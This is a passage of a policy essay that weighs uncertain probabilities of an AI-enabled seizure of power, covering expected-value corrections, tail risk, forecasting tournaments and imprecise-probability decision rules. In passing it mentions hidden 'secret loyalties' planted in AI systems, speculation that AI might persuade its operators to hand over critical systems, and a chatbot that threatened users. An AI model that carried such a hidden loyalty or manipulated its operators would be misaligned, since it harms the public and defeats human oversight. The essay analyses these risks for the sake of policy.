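One in 200 isn't a small probability by the standards of ordinary precautions. Quiggin (2018) points out in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, calls anything from 0 to 5% "extremely unlikely". Most of the risks that people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in a given year, fall in that range. Even Wilkinson, who needs no lower limit on probability, treats neglect of a 1% chance as a plain mistake. He cites experiments in which people would pay nothing to insure against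 a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss as evidence that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable.

Someone might object that what matters is the chance that the package prevents a seizure, which is smaller than the chance of a seizure. At the threshold, the package removes a fifth of a 0.5% risk, so it has one chance in 1,000 of preventing a seizure. The philosopher Bradley Monton, whose argument Wilkinson discusses, thinks long shots are a bad policy for people, who live only once and can't repeat a gamble often enough to expect a win. But governments take precautions against many unrelated dangers. A government that adopted a thousand measures like this one would expect about one of them to prevent a disaster, which seems a tolerable basis for policy.

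The situation changes if the loss includes every future generation. Suppose someone argues that a seizure could become permanent and spoil humanity's whole future, and therefore sets the loss at a trillion units instead of 1,000. The light package is then worth adopting at any probability above one in 200 billion, and the heavy restriction becomes the best option above about one in 17 billion. Every estimate in the running example is far above both thresholds, so with a loss this large, evidence about the probability of a seizure no longer has any practical effect.

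*Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* reports that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend the view that effects on the far future matter most, regard fanaticism, or letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide what to do, as one of the strongest objections to their view. If the probability of a permanent seizure is 1%, it is not fanatical to give great weight to the people who would live under it. But anyone who needs to count those people to justify a heavy restriction at a probability of one in a billion is relying on fanaticism and should say so.

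### Correcting a rough estimate

The second objection concerns numbers that aren't tiny. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set it out in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews are weak evidence and most restaurants don't deserve five stars. Karnofsky argued that we should treat estimates of how much good an action will do in the same way, starting with what we would expect of such actions in general and adjusting for a new estimate only as far as its reliability warrants. This approach, named in the philosophy blog post *Error adjusted expected value* (2011), gives nearly full weight to the well-established odds of an asteroid strike and very little to a guess that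 some future technology will destroy the world.

Suppose that our starting belief and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve. Write m₀ for the middle of the starting belief and s₀ for its spread (its standard deviation), and m₁ and s₁ for the estimate and the spread of its error. Then the corrected belief is also a bell curve, with

middle = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

spread² = 1 / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

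The middle value is an average of the two numbers, weighted by their precision. Doubling the error in an estimate cuts its weight to a quarter.

For probabilities of seizure, it makes sense to apply this to powers of ten, since the estimates differ by factors and not by fixed amounts. Take a starting point of 0.01%, which is 10⁻⁴, with a spread of one order of magnitude. That means about two chances in three that the true value lies between 0.001% and 0.1%. Then take Davidson's estimate of 10%, or 10⁻¹, and suppose its error has a spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude, so that being wrong by a factor of thirty would be unremarkable. The starting point gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/1.5², or 0.44. The corrected middle is

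(−4 × 1 − 1 × 0.44) / 1.44 = −3.08

This corresponds to a probability of about 0.08%, more than a hundred times lower than Davidson's figure. That is the median of the corrected belief. The decision depends on the mean, which is higher because the curve stretches much further upwards than downwards once we turn powers of ten back into probabilities. The corrected spread is 0.83 orders of magnitude, which makes the mean about six times the median, or 0.52%. (The curve extends slightly above 100%, and this figure counts that part as 100%.) The light package would save 1.03 units on average and cost 1, so it roughly breaks even, whereas someone who relied on the median would do nothing.

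The tie disappears when we change the assumptions. The table gives the corrected mean for three starting points, each with a spread of one order of magnitude, and for three amounts of error in the 10% estimate.

| Starting point | Error of 1 order of magnitude | Error of 1.5 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.38% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 1.2% | 0.52% | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

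In every column, someone who starts at 0.001% should reject the light package and someone who starts at 0.1% should adopt it. The reliability of Davidson's estimate matters only for someone in the middle row. The heavy restriction needs a probability of 6%, which no cell in the table reaches.

The spread of the starting belief matters at least as much as its middle. If we keep the middle at 0.01% and the error at 1.5 orders of magnitude, narrowing the starting spread to 0.5 orders of magnitude lowers the corrected mean to 0.04%, while widening it to 1.5 raises the mean to 3.8%. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, found the same sensitivity in charity evaluation. He took a published estimate that a type of health programme saves a life for $100 and assumed it came from the top 5% of such programmes. The typical programme then saves a life for about $4,500 if programmes differ in cost-effectiveness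 by four orders of magnitude, but for about $260 if they differ by only one.

The dispute about reference classes is therefore also a dispute about which prior to start from. Someone who starts from coups in mature democracies will shrink Davidson's 10% almost to zero, while someone who starts from democratic decline will barely shrink it. Karnofsky acknowledged this difficulty, writing that "To have a prior, you need a reference class, and reference classes are debatable." He preferred to state an intuition openly rather than hide it in a formula, and he denied that having only a vague prior justifies taking rough estimates at face value. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats four equally weighted probabilities as a neutral starting point.

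The correction can also raise an estimate as well as lower it, which is easy to miss when sceptics use it. Suppose someone starts at 1%, with a spread of one order of magnitude, and then hears a sceptic's estimate of 0.01%, with an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The correction raises the sceptic's estimate to a median of 0.24% and a mean of 1.4%, so this person should still adopt the light package. In a reply to Karnofsky, the philosopher Toby Ord said that he would adjust an estimate upwards if it was below average for its kind.

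More evidence would reduce the correction. A second estimate of 10%, equally rough but with unrelated errors, would raise the mean from 0.52% to about 1%. For this reason, Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. Current estimates of seizure provide little such support, because the people who gave the high figures may share the same mistakes.

Karnofsky's objection seems harder to answer when it is applied to claims about how well an action works, which were his main concern. The 20% figure for the share of risk that the light package removes is as much a guess as the probability of seizure, and when GiveWell studied such claims more closely, it usually found them too optimistic. At a corrected probability of 0.52%, the package would fail if that 20% were even slightly lower.

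If we have correctly adjusted a probability for doubts about the reasoning behind it, penalizing the estimate further counts the same doubts twice. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that we should still hesitate more to act when we are less sure of the reasoning, even after this adjustment. That could be good advice for someone who tends to adjust too little.

### How much do the extremes matter?

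Karnofsky thought that his correction also solved Pascal's mugging. Suppose that your actions typically have a value of about 0, give or take 1, and a mugger claims that paying him is worth X, where the error in the claim is also about X. The formula gives a corrected value of X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so larger claims deserve less attention. Ord objected that bell curves, even on a log scale, are the wrong shape for cases like the mugger's. A bell curve makes extreme values so rare that they hardly count, but they might count for more under a distribution with more weight at the extremes.

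Climate economists have argued for years about when to distrust a large expected loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) claimed that cost-benefit analysis of climate policy depends on outcomes that most models leave out. Past experience provides little information about extreme warming, so we can't be sure how quickly the probabilities fall as temperatures rise. Accounting for that ignorance produces a fat tail, meaning that the probabilities fall slowly. Weitzman put the chance that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C at about 5%, and by more than 20°C at about 1%, though he called these figures "unbelievably crude".

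Weitzman combined the fat tail with a standard assumption in economics, that each further loss hurts more as people become poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected harm is infinite. He avoided infinity by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on preventing one death. The result then depends heavily on that value and on how far into the tail the modeller looks.

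William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied that the expected loss is infinite only under special conditions. In a simple version from Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the probability density of consumption c shrinks like c^k as c falls towards zero, while the harm grows like 1/c^(α − 1), where α measures aversion to risk. The expected harm is finite if α is less than k + 2, so a fat tail isn't enough by itself to make it infinite. For example, it is finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite with α = 3.5 and k = 1. Nordhaus also thought the assumption of unlimited harm unrealistic, since it implies that humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit.

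Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that his argument didn't depend on the particular mathematics. The two disagreed partly over how to interpret 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Weitzman had averaged them as rival models, any of which might be right. Nordhaus preferred to treat them as repeated measurements of one quantity, which makes extreme values less likely. The same choice separates 2.8% from 0.3% in the running example. Weitzman thought his own reading was closer to what climate scientists believe, but added that the tail would remain disturbing even if Nordhaus were right.

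Nordhaus's most useful practical contribution was a test in which an analyst works out the best policy while ignoring events rarer than some cutoff, then lowers the cutoff and checks whether the policy changes. With earthquakes, planners might first consider only those likely to happen at least once a century, then add those likely once in a thousand years. The policy may hardly change. If it changes a good deal and then settles, Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance, and if it never settles, he calls it strong tail dominance. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

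Climate modellers have largely treated extreme outcomes as a weak basis for a large expected loss. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a model that limits its random shocks so that expected values stay finite. Extreme events still strongly affect the results of such models. In one study that Cai reviews, five interacting tipping points, including the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, raised the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon nearly eightfold.

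The running example is also a case of weak tail dominance. The 10% value has a large influence on the decision, but the expected loss can't exceed 1,000 units, because the example fixes the loss at that amount and a probability can't exceed 100%. The expected loss could grow without limit if there were no upper bound on the severity of seizures. Suppose losses started at 1,000 units and each tenfold increase were ten times less likely. The average loss would be about 2,700 units if we ignored losses above 100,000, and about 4,500 if we raised that cutoff to ten million. Each further increase in the cutoff would lower the light package's threshold a little more, so the threshold would depend on where we chose to stop.

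Nordhaus also noticed that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies, and that a terrible outcome affects a choice only if some option makes it less likely. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their existence would be no reason to build an asteroid defence. Similarly, suppose the light package removes a fifth of the risk when the probability of seizure is 1% or less, but does nothing when it is 10%, perhaps because a leader with that much power would ignore audits. The package would then save only 0.56 units on average, less than its cost of 1.

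## Can a government act on a probability that nobody can justify?

A democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can give good enough reasons for any estimate of existential risk from AI, by which they mainly mean the risk of human extinction. They object to governments using such estimates to set policy, but not to the estimates as academic work or as a guide for companies. If they are right, and if the same holds for seizure, a minister couldn't defend even the light package by citing an average of 2.8%, however carefully someone had worked it out.

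### Three ways to justify a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to past frequencies, derive the probability from a theory, or ask for trust in their judgement. Frequencies work well for car insurance, where choosing a different set of past accidents might change the estimate by 20%, but less well for political events. No country had ever left the eurozone when Greece seemed likely to in 2015, though the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent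 AI or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and extend the pattern to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. Some researchers have tried to use the number of computations a human brain performs to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind such predictions far shakier than those about asteroids, and even a correct prediction wouldn't show whether people would lose control.

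Forecasters must then rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Even a forecaster with a good model must allow for the chance that it is wrong, and cannot get that probability from any model.

Narayanan and Kapoor care about these failures because of the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policy needs more justification when it imposes a heavy burden, and more still when the burden falls mostly on a few people. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and individuals who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

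In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster that is closer to a seizure of power. We could press a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but would anyone act on the answer?

### What a forecasting tournament found

The essay's main evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the two groups ended up with very different estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

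| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The highest quarter of AI experts' estimates are at least 100 times the lowest quarter of superforecasters' estimates, and few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor were most struck by the written explanations, which hardly used quantitative models. Participants instead speculated about whether AI might persuade its operators to hand over critical systems, or might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these hunches deserve no more trust than anyone else's. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about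 extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than subject experts. Later results weaken the case for that choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, those with known answers by 2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three standard tests of language models, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what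 happened, and the experts 24.6%.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen, so they don't always underestimate technology. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Their record also doesn't mean that we should raise the superforecasters' 0.38%, since someone can misjudge a mathematics contest and still be right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risk. So far, the record gives no reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim but not their preference for the superforecasters.

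### Would a good record rule out exaggeration?

A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could still have an excellent record. To show this, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who judge separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million danger as 1%. The second forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point.

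Under the Brier score, which is the average squared error, the second forecaster does worse by about 0.01³/3 per event, or one three-millionth. Luck has a far larger effect, because individual scores have a variance of about 0.1. The average of N scores therefore has a standard error of √(0.1/N), which shrinks to the size of the gap only when N is about a trillion. Under a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the comparison takes about a hundred million forecasts.

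These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters judge different events, so most of the difference between their scores comes from which events each was given. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, which cancels out much of this luck. If we redo the calculation with shared questions, roughly 100,000 are enough under either rule, including about 1,000 on events with a probability below 1%. That is far more than any tournament could include, so the conclusion still holds in practice.

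But the demonstration covers only very small probabilities. If someone gave a 10% chance to each of fifty unrelated events and none happened, we would have good reason to doubt their forecasts, because that would happen only about one time in 200 if the forecasts were accurate. We would therefore notice fairly quickly if someone habitually turned 0.1% into 10%. In the running example, this exaggeration matters most, because the case for the light package depends heavily on the 10% value. Researchers can't test forecasters on fifty AI-enabled seizures, but they could test them on attempted coups, cancelled elections and leaders who defy their courts.

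Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rules encourage high estimates. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who thinks the probability could lie anywhere in a wide range does best by reporting the mean of that range, which may be much higher than the median. But the mean is the right number for a government comparing expected losses.

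### Is seizure as hard to estimate as extinction?

Generals and presidents have seized power many times, whereas human extinction has never happened. Some used a coup, and some a self-coup, in which a leader who took office legally stays by closing the legislature or suspending the constitution. Others wore down the courts and the press over several years. Seizure is therefore much closer to a Greek exit from the eurozone than to extinction on Narayanan and Kapoor's scale. A government can cite these cases in public, and citizens can check them. There is also some theory, such as Singh's account of coups, in which the main obstacle is soldiers' expectations of each other, although it doesn't yield a probability.

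However, past cases can justify only part of an estimate, and the rest is a guess about how much AI will change the rate. In the running example, a government that starts from a historical estimate of 0.1% must believe that AI multiplies the risk by at least 5 for the light package to be worth its cost, and by at least 60 for the heavy restriction to be the best option. If it starts from 0.01%, the factors are 50 and 600.

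A minister could plausibly defend a factor of 5 by identifying the checks on a ruler that AI might remove. I would be surprised if anyone could currently defend a factor of 60 to reasonable sceptics. Even the historical part is disputable, because choosing 0.1% over 0.01% means taking a side on which past cases count. The essay's argument therefore applies in a weaker form to seizure. It is a weak objection to light safeguards, at least for people who accept a moderately high starting point, but a strong one to heavy safeguards.

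### Whose freedom do the safeguards limit?

The principle behind Narayanan and Kapoor's objection protects citizens from the state, but many safeguards against seizure restrict the state or the heads of a few powerful companies. Liberal democracies have always restricted their rulers without first estimating the probability of tyranny. People who disagree about AI can still agree that no president should command an army that would obey any order, even an illegal one. Forbidding AI companies from helping with a coup takes away no freedom that anyone was entitled to.

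Other safeguards are harder to defend in this way. Keeping fully autonomous systems out of the armed forces could leave a country weaker against its enemies, and all its citizens would bear that risk. A ban on open models would restrict developers who have no interest in seizing power. Anyone who proposes such measures because of a 10% chance of seizure owes these people an explanation of where the 10% comes from.

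Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because they use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. This makes sense when the alternative to a restriction is that the state leaves people alone. But a government that replaces its soldiers with autonomous systems is also using its power, and it exposes citizens to a danger that many of them could reasonably refuse. It should have to justify that decision too, and the same lack of evidence will make this difficult.

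### Does unreliability favour doing nothing?

If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Their claim that restrictions would likely increase risk is itself a prediction about unprecedented events, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. They could instead argue that people should remain free when the evidence is inconclusive, but that principle concerns who bears the burden of proof and gives no reason to think the danger is small.

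Professional forecasters defend probabilities for unique events on more practical grounds. Words are vague, and someone who calls a seizure "very unlikely" could mean 2% or 0.0001%. In the running example, only the first figure justifies the light package. Numbers also show what each side expects. If auditors found a secret loyalty in a widely used AI system, a sceptic who had thought such a discovery nearly impossible might raise their estimate of a seizure from 0.01% to 0.1%, while someone who had expected it might go only from 10% to 11%. By comparing such changes in advance, the two could learn which evidence would bring their estimates closer together.

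Forecasts of one-off political events can also be informative. On Metaculus, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Those forecasters could follow troop movements and diplomacy from day to day, but a plot inside an AI company might leave no such evidence.

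This defence gives good reasons for stating probabilities, but it does less to show that a state may coerce people because of them. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that a state may do this, though they largely accept that giving a probability to a unique event makes sense in principle.

### Acting in order to get evidence

Waiting for better evidence has drawbacks. Sunstein notes that, until 2023, official guidance allowed US regulators to defer a decision when they lacked data, but warned them that delay and further research would also be costly. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) go further, arguing in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting can prevent the evidence from ever appearing.

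One reason is that AI companies control much of what outsiders can learn. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. A good record can also mislead when the danger has no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its 1986 launch. Casper and colleagues add that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. This history is a reason to look closely at who is asking for proof, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because an honest person can ask for proof and be right to.

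The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include government registration of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

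For seizure of power, this supports audits for secret loyalties, which would help show whether anyone is planting them and whether auditors can find them. It gives much less support to keeping autonomous systems out of the armed forces. Casper and colleagues consider the downside of process rules practically negligible, since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for a register, but an audit thorough enough to find a well-hidden loyalty could cost much more, because it would need deep access to a company's most valuable systems. Companies might also fear that reporting rules will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that restrictions were needed.

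Governments already ask for analysis of some disasters that have never happened. Under a US law on terrorism insurance, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, given an exact street corner, time and wind direction. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this method to AI. In repeated rounds, one team would write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

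The underwriters would know no more than anyone else about how often AI-enabled seizures happen, so their figures could be just as wrong as Davidson's. But they would publish their assumptions, which citizens and courts could challenge one at a time. This would meet part of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification, even if the final number was still a guess.

### Precaution without a probability

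Some legal scholars think governments can act against a catastrophe without estimating its probability. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They derive this duty from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious and irreversible harm. According to an article in Lawfare, regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until its costs and benefits are easier to quantify. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that leaving out catastrophes whose probability is unknown can seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis.

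Sunstein discusses a similar idea, which he calls the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, officials should take elaborate steps against a potentially horrific outcome when they don't know enough to assign it a probability. He is cautious about applying it because eliminating the worst outcomes from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. He also notes that earlier writers used this kind of reasoning against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples he thinks now look badly out of date.

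It is also doubtful that the principle avoids probabilities. Druzin and colleagues rely on general agreement that the risk isn't zero, but almost any disaster that someone can describe would meet that standard. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose version Sunstein examines, therefore limits the principle to realistic threats. Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. Alexander and Davidson disagree about that judgement in the case of seizure.

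Sunstein's more practical suggestion is breakeven analysis, which needs only a range of possible benefits. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it even if they don't know which values in that range are more likely. The light package fails this test because it costs 1 unit and its benefits range from 0.02 units, at a probability of 0.01%, to 20 units, at 10%. It would pass if the government could rule out probabilities below 0.5%. Officials would then have to defend only that lower limit in public, and wouldn't have to choose between 1% and 10%.

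Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter test for government action. Their essay recommends policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and useful "even if the risk is negligible". Many of the measures Casper and colleagues propose would probably pass, because incident reports and whistleblower protections also help with ordinary failures. Taken literally, though, the test excludes the light package unless its audits bring at least 1 unit of other benefits, for example by uncovering security flaws.

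The recommendation is also incomplete, because a policy that suits a range of estimates should still perform well at the top of that range. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 81 units under the light package and 65 under the heavy restriction. If the high estimates are right, a government that adopts only measures that help even when the risk is negligible would face an expected loss 16 units higher than under the heavy restriction.

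## What should be done if no single probability can be assigned?

A government could accept that the probability of a seizure of power lies between 0.01% and 10% and decline to be more exact. It would then have no average probability to compare with the thresholds of 0.5% and 6%. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Depending on the rule, the government in the running example is free to choose any of the three options, should adopt the heavy restriction, or should adopt the light package.

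### Why refuse to weight the possibilities?

An imprecise probability is a belief stated as a set or range of probabilities, with no weights assigned to them. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley did much to develop the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a belief to the opinion of a committee whose members each have an exact probability. For an AI-enabled seizure of power, one member might think mainly of coups in mature democracies and say 0.01%, while another thinks of democratic decline and says 10%. Levi argued that one person can be torn between views as a group can, and that averaging the views misrepresents the conflict.

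*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) follows Walley in explaining these ranges through betting. If a ticket pays $1,000 in the event of a seizure of power, someone who puts the probability at exactly 1% values it at $10, and will buy it for less or sell it for more. Someone whose range runs from 0.01% to 10% will pay at most 10 cents for such a ticket and won't sell one for less than $100. Between those prices, they won't trade.

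One reason to hold such a belief is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, 50% is a well-supported estimate for the next toss. People often say 50% for a coin they know nothing about too, but only because they have no reason to favour either side. A range from 0 to 100% describes the second case better. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the two estimates differ in how they respond to new evidence, since one more toss should barely change the first but could change the second a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this, but points out that this difference doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin.

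Many people do prefer known odds to unknown ones, as an example from Daniel Ellsberg shows. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, which suggests that they think blue has less than a one-in-three chance. But they also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for blue fits both choices. A dislike of unknown odds does, but the fact that this attitude is common doesn't show that a government should share it.

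A second reason is that when we use equal weights to represent ignorance, the result depends on how we describe the probability. If we give equal weight to every percentage point between 0.01% and 10%, the average probability is 5%. If we give equal weight to each tenfold range, it is 1.4%. If we write the probability as "one in N" and give equal weight to every N from 10 to 10,000, it is 0.07%. The first two averages support the light package, and the third supports doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument by Jake Chandler and gives an example from climate science. How long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls describe nearly the same fact, but equal weights on one imply unequal weights on the other.

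This is a good argument against treating equal weights as neutral, but it doesn't show that weights are impossible. Someone who has studied the reference classes may well find some more convincing than others. Levi distinguished a person who has an exact belief but can't identify it by introspection from a person whose belief is unsettled. The rules below make most sense for unsettled beliefs. Anyone who would confidently bet that the true figure is nearer 0.1% than 10% already has some weights, and should probably use them.

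### Which options can be ruled out?

An option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers agree a decision-maker should discard any dominated option. In the running example, we can treat each probability in the range as a possible case and compare expected losses. Doing nothing is best at 0.01%, the light package at 1% and the heavy restriction at 10%, so none of the three is dominated and this rule doesn't eliminate any of them.

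Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it has the lowest expected loss for at least one probability in the range. The thresholds of 0.5% and 6% both lie inside the range, so each of the three options is best at some probability in it, and the rule permits all three.

Walley's rule, which Troffaes calls maximality, is slightly more permissive. It discards an option only if a single alternative beats it at every probability in the range. Suppose a medium package costs 10 units and removes 30% of the risk. The light package is better than the medium one at any probability below 9%, and the heavy restriction is better than the medium one at any probability above 5%. The medium package is therefore never the best option, so Levi's rule excludes it. Walley's rule keeps it because neither alternative beats it across the whole range.

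Troffaes mentions an argument for Levi's stricter rule in such cases. A government could draw lots, with a 30% chance of adopting the heavy restriction and a 70% chance of adopting the light package. On average this would cost 8.2 units and remove 32% of the risk, which is cheaper and more effective than the medium package whatever the probability of a seizure of power. Governments don't draw lots over military policy, but they might get a similar result by applying the heavy restriction to only some of their forces.

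A more serious worry about both rules is that a series of choices they permit can add up to a foolish one. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Under either rule, someone with no idea how the coin is biased may refuse each bet, even though taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, as Elga later acknowledged, while other writers defend rules that allow it.

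A government might likewise adopt the heavy restriction, pay for it, and abandon it a year later before it has prevented anything. Levi's rule would permit each decision on its own, yet the country would be worse off than if it had done nothing. A government that relies on such a permissive rule should therefore choose a plan for several years instead of deciding afresh each time.

### Choosing by the worst case or by regret

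Other rules use the same range to choose a single option. The table shows each option's expected loss, with its regret in brackets. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option at that probability.

| Probability of seizure | Doing nothing | Light package | Heavy restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 (0) | 1.1 (1.0) | 25.0 (24.9) |
| 0.1% | 1 (0) | 1.8 (0.8) | 25.4 (24.4) |
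| 1% | 10 (1) | 9 (0) | 29 (20) |
| 10% | 100 (35) | 81 (16) | 65 (0) |
| Largest expected loss | 100 | 81 | 65 |
| Largest regret | 35 | 16 | 24.9 |

At a probability of 10%, for example, the heavy restriction has the lowest expected loss, 65 units. The light package has an expected loss of 81 units, so its regret is 81 − 65 = 16 units.

Under worst-case choice, or gamma-maximin, a government picks the option whose largest expected loss is smallest. Here that is the heavy restriction, with a largest expected loss of 65. The rule extends a criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald studied, which compares options by their worst possible outcomes. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, the statistician Leonard Savage objected that this criterion was too pessimistic and proposed comparing regrets instead. Under his rule, minimax regret, the government picks the option whose largest regret is smallest,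 which is the light package, with a largest regret of 16.

The two rules lead to different choices because only minimax regret counts how much the heavy restriction would waste if the risk is low. At 0.01%, the restriction imposes a loss of 25 units to prevent an expected loss of 0.06. Worst-case choice doesn't use that row, because every option in this example does worst at 10%. It therefore selects the same option as if the probability were known to be 10%, even if 99 members of the committee say 0.01% and only one says 10%. Someone might defend this rule when the top of the range would mean irreversible ruin, but the range alone doesn't justify ignoring everyone else's estimate.

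Minimax regret also depends only on extreme cases, though at both ends of the range, and it tends to favour compromise. The medium package would have a largest regret of 15, slightly less than the light package's 16, so minimax regret would select it even though it is never the best option. A blend that goes about 38% of the way from the light package to the heavy restriction would do better still, if costs and benefits grew in proportion. It would cost about 10 units, remove 35% of the risk and never do more than about 10 units worse than the best option. With an exact probability, the blend would have no advantage, because one of the two original measures would always be at least as good.

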